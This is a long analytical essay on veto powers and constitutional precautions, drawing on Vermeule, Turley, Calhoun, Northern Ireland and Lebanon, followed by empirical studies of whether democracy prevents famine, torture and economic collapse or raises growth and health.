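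Any tribune could also block his colleagues, so a rich man who wanted to stop a reform needed only one ally among the ten. In 133 BC Tiberius Gracchus proposed to reclaim public land from people who held more than the legal limit and give it to poor citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the proposal. Gracchus persuaded the assembly to remove Octavius and then passed the law. Later that year a group of senators and their followers beat Gracchus to death.

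The political theorist John McCormick tries to avoid this weakness in *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011). He would choose 51 ordinary Americans by lot each year, excluding politicians and the wealthy, and let a majority of them veto one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. Bribing the 26 people needed for a veto would be harder than bribing one person. The panel could also call a referendum, which would let it challenge existing abuses as well as new ones.

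In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, any deputy in parliament could use the *liberum veto* to cancel the work of a whole session, as Lemieux and Watkins describe in a comparison of veto points. Nobles valued it as a defence of their liberty against the king and one another. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session passed any laws. Russia and Prussia paid deputies to keep the country weak, and between 1772 and 1795 they and Austria divided the country among themselves. Hamilton warned of this kind of interference in *Federalist 22*, in a passage that Rae quotes. He argued that if a government needs more than a majority to make peace, a foreign ally who wants the war to continue can more easily use "bribes and intrigues" to prevent peace.

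The serfs who worked the nobles' land had no deputies, so the liberum veto did not protect them from their landlords even when it worked as the nobles intended.

### Slaveholders and the Senate

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, wrote the most elaborate American defence of a veto for minorities. His *Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851, after his death, argues that a numerical majority will exploit everyone else unless each major interest can block measures that harm it. He called the agreement of all these interests a *concurrent majority*. He had already claimed that a state could nullify the federal tariff of 1828, which he thought enriched northern manufacturers at the South's expense. By the 1840s, as Rae points out, federal policy was turning further against the South, so Calhoun needed a theory that offered both a defence against new measures and an escape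 from existing ones.

In the abstract, this resembles the case for the tribunes, but the southern interest that Calhoun most wanted to protect was slavery, which he called a positive good. Southerners already had much of the blocking power he wanted. For three decades after 1820, Congress kept the numbers of slave and free states roughly equal, so neither side could control the Senate. In 1846 and 1847, the House voted to ban slavery from any territory taken from Mexico, but the Senate never agreed.

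After emancipation, southern senators used the filibuster to similar effect. The House passed a bill in 1922 to make lynching a federal crime, and southern Democrats stopped it by refusing to let the Senate do other business. The House passed similar bills in 1937 and 1940, but the Senate passed neither. The Senate first ended a filibuster against a civil rights bill in 1964, when it voted 71 to 29 to close debate on what became the Civil Rights Act.

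Lynching was mostly private violence that local officials tolerated or joined, so federal inaction left its victims exposed. The senators said they were defending a regional minority, but that minority was oppressing a weaker one. Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting.

Lemieux and Watkins reject the filibuster for many of the same reasons they reject the liberum veto. The filibuster's supporters reply that a more sympathetic minority may need it one day. That could happen, since a filibuster that blocked voting rights in 1960 could have blocked their repeal in 1970. But the rule lets 41 senators obstruct a bill for any reason, and doesn't reserve that power for people with basic interests at stake.

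### Sharing power between communities

Northern Ireland is a harder case for Shapiro. Unionists, who were mostly Protestant, governed it from 1921 to 1972, while Catholics complained of discrimination in housing, jobs and local elections. Catholics couldn't expect to join the next majority, because voting followed a religious division that hardly changed. The 1998 agreement required the two sides to govern together. It also led to a rule under which 30 of the Assembly's 108 members could demand that a measure win support from both unionists and nationalists. The rule gave a veto to people who had good reason to fear being outvoted, and it was part of a settlement that largely ended a conflict in which about 3,500 people had died.

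Parties also used the veto for other purposes. In 2015 the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage by 53 to 52, and the Democratic Unionist Party used the veto to block it. Gay couples lived in both communities and had no bloc of their own. Members who identified as neither unionist nor nationalist could vote, but their votes did not count towards either side's consent. In 2019 the parliament in London, where no party had a veto of this kind, passed a same-sex marriage law for Northern Ireland.

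Lebanon divides offices and parliamentary seats among its religious communities. Since the civil war of 1975–90, major cabinet decisions have required the support of two thirds of ministers when the cabinet cannot reach consensus, so a bloc with more than a third can stop them. This reassures communities that remember massacres, but it also helps their leaders avoid scrutiny. An explosion at Beirut's port killed more than 200 people in 2020. The following year two Shia parties, Hezbollah and Amal, kept the cabinet from meeting for three months while they demanded the removal of the judge investigating the explosion. A veto could not help the victims, who needed the investigation to go ahead.

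As a remedy, *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) proposes requiring a community to justify its veto with reasons that are fair to everyone affected. The community's own opinion of its vital interests would not be enough. A veto of a law banning a minority's language from schools would probably pass this test, while the veto of same-sex marriage would probably fail. But somebody has to apply the test, and a minority that distrusts the majority may also distrust the judge.

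### A veto for every major faction

In *The Worst Form Of Government (Except For Everything Else We’ve Tried)*, John Wentworth argues much more broadly that countries such as Britain and the United States succeeded by giving each major faction a de facto veto and holding elections within the factions. Under simple majority rule, 51 per cent of a divided country can take revenge on the other 49. He thinks something close to this happened in Iraq, where Shiites won 48 per cent of the seats in 2005, a sectarian government followed, and many Sunnis eventually rebelled. His best guess is that vetoes for each group would have prevented the civil war.

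His readers objected that the United Kingdom doesn't fit. A party with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law, and the House of Lords can usually only delay it. The counterexample is damaging because Britain is one of the countries Wentworth counts as a success. Another reader suggested a different explanation for stability. If religion, class and ethnicity divide people along different lines, no majority forms against the same people every time. Shapiro relies on the same mechanism. It also fits Northern Ireland, the part of the United Kingdom where the divisions did line up and which adopted vetoes.

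Wentworth's main evidence comes from the United States. The two houses of Congress weighted votes differently, which gave the South a veto, and he says civil war broke out when the expected admission of Kansas was about to end it. The dates don't fit this explanation well. The slave states lost their equality in the Senate when California joined in 1850, and by 1860 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states. South Carolina seceded weeks after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any slave state. A looser version of the thesis, in which slaveholders rebelled once they could no longer count on blocking federal action against slavery, is still plausible.

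Even this version leaves out the people who had no faction. The 1860 census counted nearly four million enslaved people. In South Carolina they were 57 per cent of the population, so elections "within the faction" excluded most of the people it claimed to include, and its leaders used their veto to keep them enslaved. Wentworth deals with slavery in an aside, saying that a full reply would compare the costs of the war with how much it improved the lives of former slaves, and that he would rather not have a civil war "all else equal". But the peace before 1861 depended on daily violence against people who could not vote or block anything. Counting that period as a success means treating violence between factions, but not violence within one, as a failure of government.

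Groups that can cause serious trouble if ignored tend to get a de facto veto. This is why such pacts can prevent wars, and also why they leave out the weakest people. One reader asked why the formula should not also apply inside each faction, which might have its own unhappy 48 per cent. Repeating it within ever smaller groups would eventually give every person a veto, as in the Polish parliament, and Rae's argument would apply again.

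### Holders, defaults and threats

A veto is most useful to the people who can control its holder. The tribunes protected debtors when they answered to debtors, and Octavius protected large landholders. General terms such as "minority" can hide this difference, since a dissident and a general with soldiers may both be in the minority. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, which defends a "robust but minimalist" set of limits on majorities, lists many institutions that can restrain an elected majority, including civil liberties and constitutional courts, but also armies and monarchs with a veto over government policy.

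Whether a veto helps the cannery workers also depends on where the danger comes from. If ministers plan to use emergency powers to close union offices, a veto held by an ally could save the union. If the danger is the owner's order to work while ill, the workers need a law, and every additional veto makes the law harder to pass. They might also strike. Levine argues in *citizens against domination* that the state is not uniquely capable of dominating people or of preventing domination. A strike works rather like the tribunes' veto over elections, because the owner needs the workers' cooperation every day. But Shapiro points out that American unions owed much of their success to a federal law, the Wagner Act of 1935, so even the power to strike may depend on a legislature that can pass laws.

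Whom a veto protects also depends on the status quo, which constitutional designers can partly choose by deciding what happens when people fail to agree. If emergency powers lapse after ninety days unless the legislature renews them, a minority with a veto can end them, but if they continue until the legislature repeals them, the same minority can keep them in force. Someone who mainly fears the ministers will want their powers to lapse by default. Someone who mainly fears the cannery owner will want an order for paid sick leave to continue by default, and the same legislature could arrange both.

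## Guarding against the worst or weighing all the risks

An emergency law that expires after ninety days protects people from ministers who want to keep their powers, but it also takes those powers from honest ministers if an epidemic lasts longer. The Harvard legal scholar Adrian Vermeule distinguishes two ways of deciding whether such a limit is worth having. In *precautionary* constitutional design, drafters write rules to guard against the worst abuses that officials might commit. In *optimizing* design, they weigh every political risk, including the risks that precautions create, and adopt a precaution only if it does more good than harm.

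In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, a chapter of his book *The Constitution of Risk* (2013), Vermeule compares the first approach to the rule that a drug company must show a new drug is safe before selling it. Anyone who wants to give officials a power must show that it is safe, and any uncertainty counts against them. The Antifederalists, who opposed ratifying the American constitution, often argued this way. One of them, writing as Brutus, argued that a people should never give its rulers a power whose use could harm the people. The philosopher David Hume thought that people designing a government should assume every man is a knave, whether or not most men are.

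Suppose that refusing the ministers' request would lead to 1,000 deaths, that granting it would do no harm if they are honest, and that abuse would do as much harm as 6,000 deaths. Someone who compares only the worst outcome of each choice, a method called *maximin*, refuses the request even if the chance of abuse is one in a million. Someone who weighs each harm by its probability refuses only if the chance of abuse is above one in six, because 6,000 × 1/6 = 1,000.

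The second person still has to know how bad the abuse could be. If it could end in a dictatorship that does as much harm as 100,000 deaths, she should refuse whenever the chance of that is above 1 per cent. Vermeule borrows the term *fat tail* for extreme outcomes that are rare, but more likely than they would be under a bell curve. A designer who assumes a bell curve will treat a slide into dictatorship as practically impossible and take too few precautions. This is a good argument for caution that doesn't depend on maximin.

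### Precautions in Athens

Precautionary design is much older than liberal constitutions, as Adriaan Lanni and Vermeule point out in *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens* (2013). Most Athenian officials got their posts by lot and served for a single year on a board, usually with nine colleagues, so nobody had long to build a following. Under the *graphe paranomon*, any citizen could prosecute another for proposing a decree contrary to the laws, and the decree had no force until a jury decided. In an ostracism, the banishment without trial that Popper admired, at least 6,000 citizens had to vote, and the man named most often left for ten years but kept his property.

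Some ancient precautions were more violent. Plutarch says that the Roman consul Publicola let anyone kill a would-be tyrant without trial, as long as the killer could prove the victim's guilt afterwards. The reasoning was that a successful tyrant would soon be too powerful to put on trial. The Athenians passed a similar law in about 336 BC.

But the Athenians didn't apply their precautions everywhere. They elected their generals and let them serve repeatedly, and Pericles held the post for about fifteen years in a row. Apparently they thought losing an experienced commander was worse than the risk of keeping one.

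### Four objections to precautions

In the next chapter, *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule collects the objections that critics have made to constitutional precautions since the eighteenth century.

A precaution can be futile if the conditions that make it necessary also give officials a reason to ignore it. Some Antifederalists wanted to forbid a standing army in peacetime. Hamilton replied that Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both had to raise troops against unrest at home, and that "parchment provisions" could not withstand public necessity. Some modern scholars want judges to uphold emergency measures only when the legislature has clearly authorised them, but Vermeule expects frightened judges to find that authority in any statute that seems relevant. In 411 BC the organisers of an oligarchic coup in Athens had the assembly suspend the *graphe paranomon*, the procedure most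 likely to stop them, before they proposed replacing the democracy.

The legal scholar Jonathan Turley (2015) answers these objections in *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book. He says that a broken rule isn't necessarily futile, since presidents can commit impeachable offences without making the rules against them pointless. He adds that judges who panic would be just as unreliable at weighing risks. This seems right. Futility counts against a precaution only if something else would work better, such as giving another official a motive to enforce the limit, as Madison wanted.

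The jeopardy argument against a precaution is that it may endanger something else of value. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt protects innocent defendants, but it also frees some guilty ones who will hurt other people. Madison wrote in *Federalist 41* that any power to advance public happiness "involves a discretion which may be misapplied and abused". Vermeule concludes that the best achievable amount of political abuse is greater than zero. For example, anyone who accepts a police force accepts some risk of police misconduct.

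Turley replies that when someone names a competing risk, we also need to know how large it is and whether we could reduce it in another way. A government that fears a speech will start a riot can prepare to police the riot and leave the speaker alone.

**Perversity.** A precaution may cause the abuse it was meant to prevent. Hamilton warned that if fear of a national army defeated the union, the states would arm against each other, and Americans would end up with many standing armies and more powerful executives. Vermeule makes a similar objection to the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's proposal to require larger and larger majorities in Congress to renew emergency powers. If legislators know that the powers will be hard to renew, they may grant them more readily.

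The same could be true of our ninety-day limit, but the limit might still be worthwhile. If it led legislators to declare twice as many emergencies but made each one last a quarter as long, ministers would hold emergency powers for half as much time overall.

Athens also provides a possible example of perversity. In 415 BC, citizens who feared a plot against the democracy recalled the general Alcibiades from Sicily to stand trial. He fled to Sparta, gave the Spartans advice that helped them defeat Athens, and later encouraged the men who planned the coup of 411. He might have betrayed Athens even without the recall.

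Vermeule also suggests that checks and balances could lead to dictatorship if they block reform for so long that the public welcomes a leader who sweeps them away. He cites studies of Latin American presidents but acknowledges that José Antonio Cheibub disputes them. Cheibub argues that unstable countries were more likely to have presidential systems in the first place. Turley complains that such arguments treat what is merely possible as likely.

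A precaution may be unnecessary if courts can correct abuses afterwards. In 1819 the US Supreme Court barred states from taxing federal bodies because "the power to tax involves the power to destroy". When later judges extended this protection to private companies that sold goods to the government, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that the power to tax was not the power to destroy "while this Court sits". He meant that the Court could strike down a tax that proved destructive.

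American courts use both methods against biased judges. A judge with money at stake in a case must step aside, even without proof that the money would influence him. But a medical board can investigate a doctor and then judge her, unless she shows that the risk of unfairness in her own case is intolerably high. The difference makes sense if we weigh the risks. Another judge can usually hear the first case with little disruption, whereas separating investigators from judges everywhere would disrupt much of the federal administration.

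Turley thinks case-by-case correction works badly for speech, because people who don't know whether a court will protect them may keep quiet, and then no case reaches the court.

Vermeule adopts what the economist Albert Hirschman called the *mature position*: action and inaction both carry risks, and we should assess and guard against both. Weighing the risks may still lead to a strict precaution on a particular subject, like the rule about judges with money at stake. Vermeule objects to adopting strict rules as a general policy without considering their disadvantages.

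### Appointments while the Senate is away

Vermeule's main example is a dispute about how American presidents fill senior posts. They normally need the Senate's consent, but the constitution lets them fill vacancies during "the Recess of the Senate", with appointments that expire at the end of its next session. Bill Clinton made 139 recess appointments and George W. Bush made 171.

In January 2012 Barack Obama used the power to appoint three members of the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers. Without them the board had too few members to decide cases. Noel Canning, a bottling company that had lost a case before the board, argued that the appointments were invalid.

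A federal appeals court agreed in 2013, holding that "the Recess" meant only the break between two annual sessions of Congress, not a break within a session. The judges worried that presidents could otherwise make appointments whenever they liked, even over a weekend or lunch. Vermeule (2013), in *Recess Appointments and Precautionary Constitutionalism*, called this reasoning myopic because it considered only one side's risks. The table includes Turley's concerns as well as Vermeule's.

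| Risks of allowing appointments during breaks within a session | Risks of forbidding them |
|---|---|
| Presidents avoid the Senate's judgment of their nominees | Offices that Congress created stay empty |
| Presidents treat shorter and shorter breaks as recesses | A minority of senators can block nominees by filibuster |
| Senators lose a means of getting answers and concessions about federal agencies | A frustrated president claims an even wider power of appointment |

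Vermeule thought that two other rules would have balanced these risks better. The court could have followed past practice, in which presidents seldom made such appointments in breaks much shorter than ten days. Or it could have drawn what he called a "perfectly determinate" line at three days and counted any longer break as a recess, since neither house of Congress may adjourn for more than three days during a session without the other's consent.

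The three-day rule was less determinate than he thought. Vermeule says the break in this case lasted twenty days, while Turley says it lasted only a few. They disagree because the Senate was holding *pro forma* sessions every few days, brief meetings at which it normally did no business. Anyone applying the rule would first have to decide whether those meetings counted as interrupting the break.

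Turley also thinks that Vermeule exaggerates the harm from vacancies, because an acting official usually does the work until the Senate confirms someone. He concedes that this couldn't solve the labour board's problem. (He had testified to Congress that Obama's appointments were flagrantly unconstitutional, so he was hardly a neutral reviewer. But Vermeule had taken a side as well.)

Vermeule and Turley disagree most about the risk of a backlash. Vermeule feared that a frustrated president might, for example, declare nominees confirmed if the Senate took too long to vote. Turley points out that the courts could strike this down too, which is the kind of later remedy Vermeule recommends elsewhere. Frustration over delayed nominations instead led the Senate's majority to end the filibuster for most nominations in November 2013. This is some evidence against Vermeule's prediction, though it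 was possible only because Obama's party controlled the Senate.

The Supreme Court decided the case in 2014. According to *NLRB v. Noel Canning*, an article published by the Cato Institute, all nine justices thought the appointments were invalid but disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia and three others relied on the Constitution's text, while Justice Stephen Breyer and the majority relied on the clause's purpose of keeping the government running. The majority allowed appointments during breaks within a session, but presumed that a break of less than ten days was too short, except in very unusual circumstances.

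The ten-day line resembles one of Vermeule's proposals. But the majority also let the Senate decide when it was in session, as long as it could do business. Senators can therefore prevent recess appointments by holding a short meeting every three days. The House of Representatives can force these meetings by refusing to consent to a longer break, which gives it some power over appointments even though it has no vote on nominees.

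### Who does the weighing

Turley mainly objects that Vermeule never defines the risks precisely or ranks them. Vermeule treats the growth of presidential power as a modest danger, while Turley thinks it could destroy the constitutional system, and the mature position offers no way to decide which of them is right. Turley also doubts that everything important in a constitution is a risk. He argues that people value free speech for itself, and that we lose something when we describe it as the risk of censorship.

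Vermeule partly accepts the first point. He says the mature position is useful mainly for excluding bad arguments, such as demands for complete safety from one kind of abuse. It leaves open whether judges or legislators should do the weighing. But a serious problem remains, because the officials the rule is supposed to restrain may be the ones doing the weighing.

Suppose that, over many emergencies, ministers ask 100 times to keep their powers beyond 90 days. Eighty of the requests are honest and useful, and the other 20 are attempts to entrench the government. A fixed limit blocks them all. A reviewer who judges each request separately, and is right nine times in ten, approves 72 good extensions and 2 bad ones. The fixed limit is better than this reviewer only if the harm from a bad extension is more than 36 times the benefit of a good one.

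If the ministers control the figures that the reviewer sees, they may get 15 of the 20 bad requests past her. The fixed limit is then better when the ratio of harm to benefit is above 4.8 (72/15). Their success might also encourage other ministers to try. If bad requests doubled to 40 and 30 got through, the fixed limit would be better at any ratio above 2.4 (72/30). A crude rule can therefore be better than a careful calculation when the officials being checked can manipulate the calculation.

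Vermeule replies that officials' biases don't all point the same way. Some judges are too frightened of terrorists, but others are too frightened of the government, a reaction he calls "libertarian panic". This is a good answer to claims about how people misjudge danger, but it is less convincing about self-interest, because we can usually predict which way a minister will lean when she decides whether to keep her own powers. However, her opponents also have an interest in denying her those powers if they expect to benefit when the government fails.

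The two sides could agree that designers should weigh the risks when they write the rule, and that ministers should then have to follow it without weighing the risks again. Vermeule accepts that his method can lead to strict rules, but he would want evidence about the officials concerned. Even a strict rule has to be hard to manipulate. A limit of ninety days per emergency, for example, won't restrain ministers much if they can declare a new emergency on the ninety-first day.

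### When power is too divided and too concentrated

In *Democratic Design and the Twin Contemporary Challenges of Fragmented and Unduly Concentrated Political Power*, the constitutional scholar Stephen Gardbaum warns of dangers on both sides. He says that democracies need governments that are effective, stable and accountable, and legislatures that represent people and deliberate. No constitution can maximize all of these at once, so he thinks designers should secure a minimum of each and then try to balance them. He quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Gould on a similar dilemma for progressives, "the tension between enabling effective lawmaking and preventing misrule".

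Gardbaum argues that political parties make this balance harder to strike. A party that controls both the government and the legislature concentrates power, even if the constitution separates the two bodies completely. If rival parties control them, each body may block the other's work. A country can go from one situation to the other in a single election, without changing its constitution. A designer who weighs the risks therefore has to consider the parties that may win in future as well as those in power when she writes the rules.

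Gardbaum is interested in *semi-parliamentary* government as a way of reducing both dangers. Voters elect two chambers under different voting systems, so one party is unlikely to control both. The first chamber can dismiss the government, while the second can veto laws but can't dismiss the government. A government can therefore stay in office without being able to pass whatever laws it likes. Gardbaum would adapt the idea for countries with presidents. But a second chamber with a firm veto could still block a quarantine, so the design works best if the government can find different allies for different laws.

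### Evidence that would favour either approach

To choose between a precaution and case-by-case weighing, we would first want to know how often officials abuse a power when they have it, and how often people suffer when officials lack it. Comparing countries can help, but Cheibub's objection applies here too. If countries adopt strict limits because they already have dangerous rulers, the limits will appear to cause abuse. We would learn more from similar governments that gain or lose the same power for reasons unrelated to their behavior.

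The average severity of past abuses can mislead, because the worst kind may not have occurred in the period studied. If 99 abuses each do as much harm as one death and the hundredth does as much as 100,000 deaths, the hundredth accounts for nearly all the harm. Evidence of such extremes favours precautions, unless the precautions can also end in catastrophe. For example, a limit on government power that makes a deadly epidemic much worse might help a dictator win support. Maximin then gives no clear answer, because the worst outcome could occur with or without the limit.

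Judging whether later remedies work would require evidence of what courts and voters do. If courts usually return requisitioned buildings within months and award compensation for the damage, there is little need to forbid requisition in advance. If they usually wait until the emergency is over, the case for a strict limit is stronger, particularly for irreversible losses. A court can compensate an opposition leader for six months of wrongful imprisonment, but if she missed an election while in prison, the government that imprisoned her may have won it and may by then be choosing the judges.

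We could also test whether officials can be trusted to weigh the risks. Ministers who ask for more time usually predict what will happen without it, and when a legislature refuses, we can compare the predictions with the results. If their forecasts are wrong about equally often in both directions, there is less reason to restrict their discretion. If they nearly always exaggerate the danger, there is more reason to set a fixed limit, or at least to require that someone else make the forecasts.

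## What democracies have prevented and what they have produced

Researchers can't assign countries to democracy or dictatorship at random, so they compare countries that also differ in other ways. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) reports that from 1960 to 2010, income per person averaged about $8,100 in democracies and $2,100 elsewhere, and child deaths per 1,000 births averaged 33 in democracies and 77 elsewhere. These gaps don't measure democracy's effect, because prosperity may help countries stay democratic. Better studies follow the same countries before and after a change of regime, or use chance events that changed one factor and left the others the same.

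### Famines

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known claim about what democracies prevent, writing in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever taken place "in a functioning democracy". He compared cases, above all India and China. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, when Britain ruled India. Independent India has had severe droughts but no famine on that scale. China's famine of 1958–61 killed about 30 million people by Sen's count, and the government kept up the policies behind it for three years. No newspaper could report the deaths, and no opposition party could campaign on them.

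Sen thinks a government can usually stop a famine cheaply, for example by hiring hungry people for public works so that they can buy food. Rulers who let one continue therefore either don't know about it or don't have to care. A free press keeps them informed, and elections give them a reason to act.

Critics point to famines and food crises under elected governments, including Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can reply that few people died in some of these cases, or that the democracy wasn't functioning. The second reply risks making Sen's claim true by definition. Sudan, the hardest case, had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south. Most of the victims lived in a war zone or had fled one, and the government didn't need their votes.

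Sen's claim doesn't clearly support either conception of democracy. Leaving people to starve after a drought is wrongful inaction, but Chinese officials also seized grain from hungry villages and punished people who reported the hunger, which is plainly abuse. A calculation by Sen and Jean Drèze in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) separates the two conceptions better. In the mid-1980s, India's ordinary death rate was 12 per 1,000 people and China's was 7. For India's 781 million people, that difference meant about 3.9 million extra deaths a year, so every eight years India lost more people to ordinary poverty and disease than China had lost in its famine. Elections and newspapers had protected Indians from a sudden catastrophe but had not given them adequate clinics. A preventive thinker would expect this result, although two countries can't establish a general rule.

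### Torture and political killing

In *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007), the political scientist Christian Davenport compared levels of repression across 137 countries and over time, from 1976 to 1996, measuring electoral participation and competition separately from limits on the executive. Participation and competition generally went with less torture and mass killing. Other aspects of democracy had no consistent effect, and violent conflict could overwhelm the benefit of elections.

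In an earlier article, Davenport and David Armstrong (2004) found that democracy protects against abuse only above a threshold. Among countries with low or middling democracy scores, a higher score made no visible difference to abuse. Above the threshold, higher scores went with less abuse. A dictator who permits a weak opposition and a managed election therefore probably does not make his prisoners safer.

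Studies of this kind mostly rely on scores that coders assign after reading the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Investigators can learn more about abuse in police cells in an open country than in a closed one, which would make democracies look worse than they are. Some indexes of democracy make democracies look better than they are because they already take political violence into account, so part of the correlation between democracy and less abuse is true by definition.

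Even so, these findings favour the preventive conception more clearly than any evidence about famine does, since torture is abuse whatever else a government achieves. The support is weaker for emergencies, because elections do least to stop torture during civil wars, when rulers have the most reason to use it.

### Economic collapses

*Democracy and Development* (2000), by Adam Przeworski, Michael Alvarez, José Antonio Cheibub and Fernando Limongi, compared economic growth in 141 countries from 1950 to 1990. Because democracies are more likely to survive in rich countries, the study corrected for this statistically. Total income grew at about the same average rate under democracy and dictatorship. But growth varied much more under dictatorships, which produced most of the economic miracles and most of the disasters.

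Countries with the same average growth rate can expose their people to very different losses. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year for twenty years ends up 49 per cent larger. One that grows by 7 per cent a year for a decade and then shrinks by 3 per cent a year for another also averages 2 per cent, and it ends up 45 per cent larger. But people in the second country lose about a quarter of their income in the bad decade. A promotional thinker who looks only at average growth would see little difference between the two, while someone who wants protection from the worst outcomes would prefer the first.

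Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied whether individual leaders affect economic growth. They collected 57 cases since the Second World War in which a national leader died in office from illness or an accident, and compared growth before and after. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a pattern of unusually large changes in growth suggests that the leaders mattered. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. They found this effect in autocracies but could not detect one in democracies.

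If democratic institutions restrain bad leaders, as the results suggest, they would have to restrain gifted ones too, because growth sometimes fell after an autocrat's death. The sample is also small, with only 57 deaths split between autocracies and democracies, so failing to detect an effect in democracies doesn't prove that there is none.

Economists who study volatility directly have reached a similar result. Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak (2005), for example, found that growth was steadier in more democratic countries. Bad data could distort such comparisons. Luis Martínez (2022) used satellite images of lights at night to estimate that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about a third. But rulers who hide slumps make their economies look steadier than they are, so the comparisons probably understate the advantage of democracies.

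### Growth and health

The promotional conception needs evidence that democracy improves ordinary results, and Acemoglu and his co-authors provide the best-known evidence on growth. They counted a country as democratic only when several existing indexes agreed, which gave them 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. They also noticed that income tends to dip just before a country becomes democratic. Anyone who compares the years just before and after the change could therefore mistake a recovery for a benefit of democracy, or the slump for a harm caused by it.

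Their main model predicts the logarithm of a country's income per person from five things:

income this year = β × democracy + Σ γⱼ × income *j* years ago + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect absorbs whatever is permanently different about a country, the year effect absorbs worldwide booms and slumps, and four years of past income account for the dip. In Acemoglu and colleagues' preferred version, β is about 0.8 per cent and the γ terms add up to 0.963. Democracy adds 0.8 per cent in the first year, most of the gain carries over into the next year, and the gains build up towards

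0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 per cent

After 25 years the gain is about 17 per cent, though estimates from other versions of the model range from 8.5 to 29.5 per cent. Two further methods gave similar results, including one that relies on regional waves of democratisation, such as the one in Latin America in the 1980s. The headline figure of 20 per cent over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points a year.

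The main model requires "a strong assumption" that countries which become democratic would otherwise have grown like other countries with the same recent and long-run income levels. A new generation of capable officials could break this assumption by bringing both elections and growth. The regional waves help, because officials in one country have little influence over revolutions in the next, but a wave can also bring new trade or foreign aid, which could affect growth themselves. The result is much better evidence than the raw gap in incomes, though it contradicts a good deal of earlier work, including Przeworski and his colleagues, who found no difference on average.

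Acemoglu and colleagues find signs that democracies also invest more in schooling and health care, but call this evidence less clear-cut. Other researchers have disagreed for years about whether democracy improves health. Michael Ross (2006) argued that earlier studies had left out autocracies with good health records because those countries published little data. Once he filled the gaps and compared each country with itself over time, he found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child deaths.

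Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) made up for the missing data with surveys in which African mothers listed all their children. He compared siblings born before and after their country became democratic, so that differences between families would not affect the result. He found that democratisation in sub-Saharan Africa after the Cold War reduced infant mortality by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12 per cent of the average rate. This design is more convincing than comparing national averages, but the study covers one region in a period when foreign donors were rewarding reform, so the donors may account for some of the improvement. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2019) studied adults in 170 countries and found that life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, rose by an average of 3 per cent in the ten years after a move to democracy.

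These studies support a modest promotional claim, that democracy makes an ordinary country somewhat richer and probably healthier. They also make it hard to argue that democracy is good only for stopping tyrants. Still, the average gain in growth is about half the gain Jones and Olken attribute to a leader one standard deviation better than average. For people in an autocracy, which ruler they happen to get seems to matter more than the average economic advantage of democracy.

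### Elections or limits on the executive

None of the growth results so far show which part of democracy raises growth. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that free elections, checks on the executive and wider participation tend to improve together after a transition, so their 20 per cent is the combined effect of these changes. Most of it could come from competition for votes, in which case it is little evidence about the effect of vetoes. If it comes mostly from courts and legislatures that restrain the president, then institutions designed to prevent abuse also produce prosperity, and the finding can't favour one conception over the other.

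In *Which Institutions Rule?*, Vanessa Boese and Markus Eberhardt (2022) tried to separate the effects of individual democratic institutions by using detailed ratings of each. Freedom of expression, clean elections and legislative limits on the executive had the strongest links to long-run growth. These effects are hard to separate because experts who admire a country may rate all its institutions highly, and because the institutions themselves tend to strengthen and weaken together. Gary Cox and Barry Weingast (2018) concluded that a strong legislature mattered more than good elections for the stability of growth. Davenport found that good elections mattered more than a strong legislature for preventing torture.

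Studies within a single country can change one institution while holding the rest of the constitution fixed, and Brazil has supplied several:

- **Voting.** Thomas Fujiwara (2015) studied the introduction of electronic voting machines in 1998. Paper ballots had required voters to write down names or numbers, and officials discarded many that poorly educated people had filled in wrongly. Only places with more than 40,500 voters got the machines that year, so Fujiwara could compare places just above and just below the line. The machines in effect gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate. State governments then spent more on health care, and mothers with little schooling had fewer underweight babies.
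- **Re-election.** Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used audits of randomly chosen towns. Mayors who could run again stole 27 per cent less than mayors in their final term.
- **Prosecution.** With Eric Avis, the same two economists (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent, mostly because mayors feared the courts rather than the voters.

The voting machines changed neither the courts nor the legislature, so Fujiwara's result is good evidence that voting alone can produce better government. The studies of mayors show that elections and courts each prevent some abuse. But all three studies concern places where a national government ensured that local elections were real. Elections and courts may be less able to deter a president who controls the police.

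The evidence therefore gives some support to Popper over Madison, because the power to remove officials prevents abuse as well as improving services. It gives much less support to vetoes themselves, because ratings of legislative strength combine the power to block a bill with the powers to question ministers, cut their budgets and dismiss them.

### One party in every branch

A country can have all the recommended institutions without any of them restraining anyone. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that this happens in the United States whenever one party wins the presidency and both houses of Congress. Madison expected senators to defend the Senate, but modern senators depend on their party for money, policy and their chance of re-election, so they have little reason to embarrass a president from the same party. Under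 unified government, the separate approvals of the House, the Senate and the president therefore come close to being a single approval. The rivalry between the branches returns when different parties control them.

Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz (2008) tested part of this with records of congressional investigations of the executive from 1953 to 2006. Committees investigated more often and for longer under divided government, especially in the House of Representatives. Counting investigations doesn't separate necessary scrutiny from harassment, but it shows that oversight depends on which party controls a committee as well as on the committee's legal powers. Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the opposition party some of those powers directly, as Germany does by letting a minority of legislators demand an inquiry.

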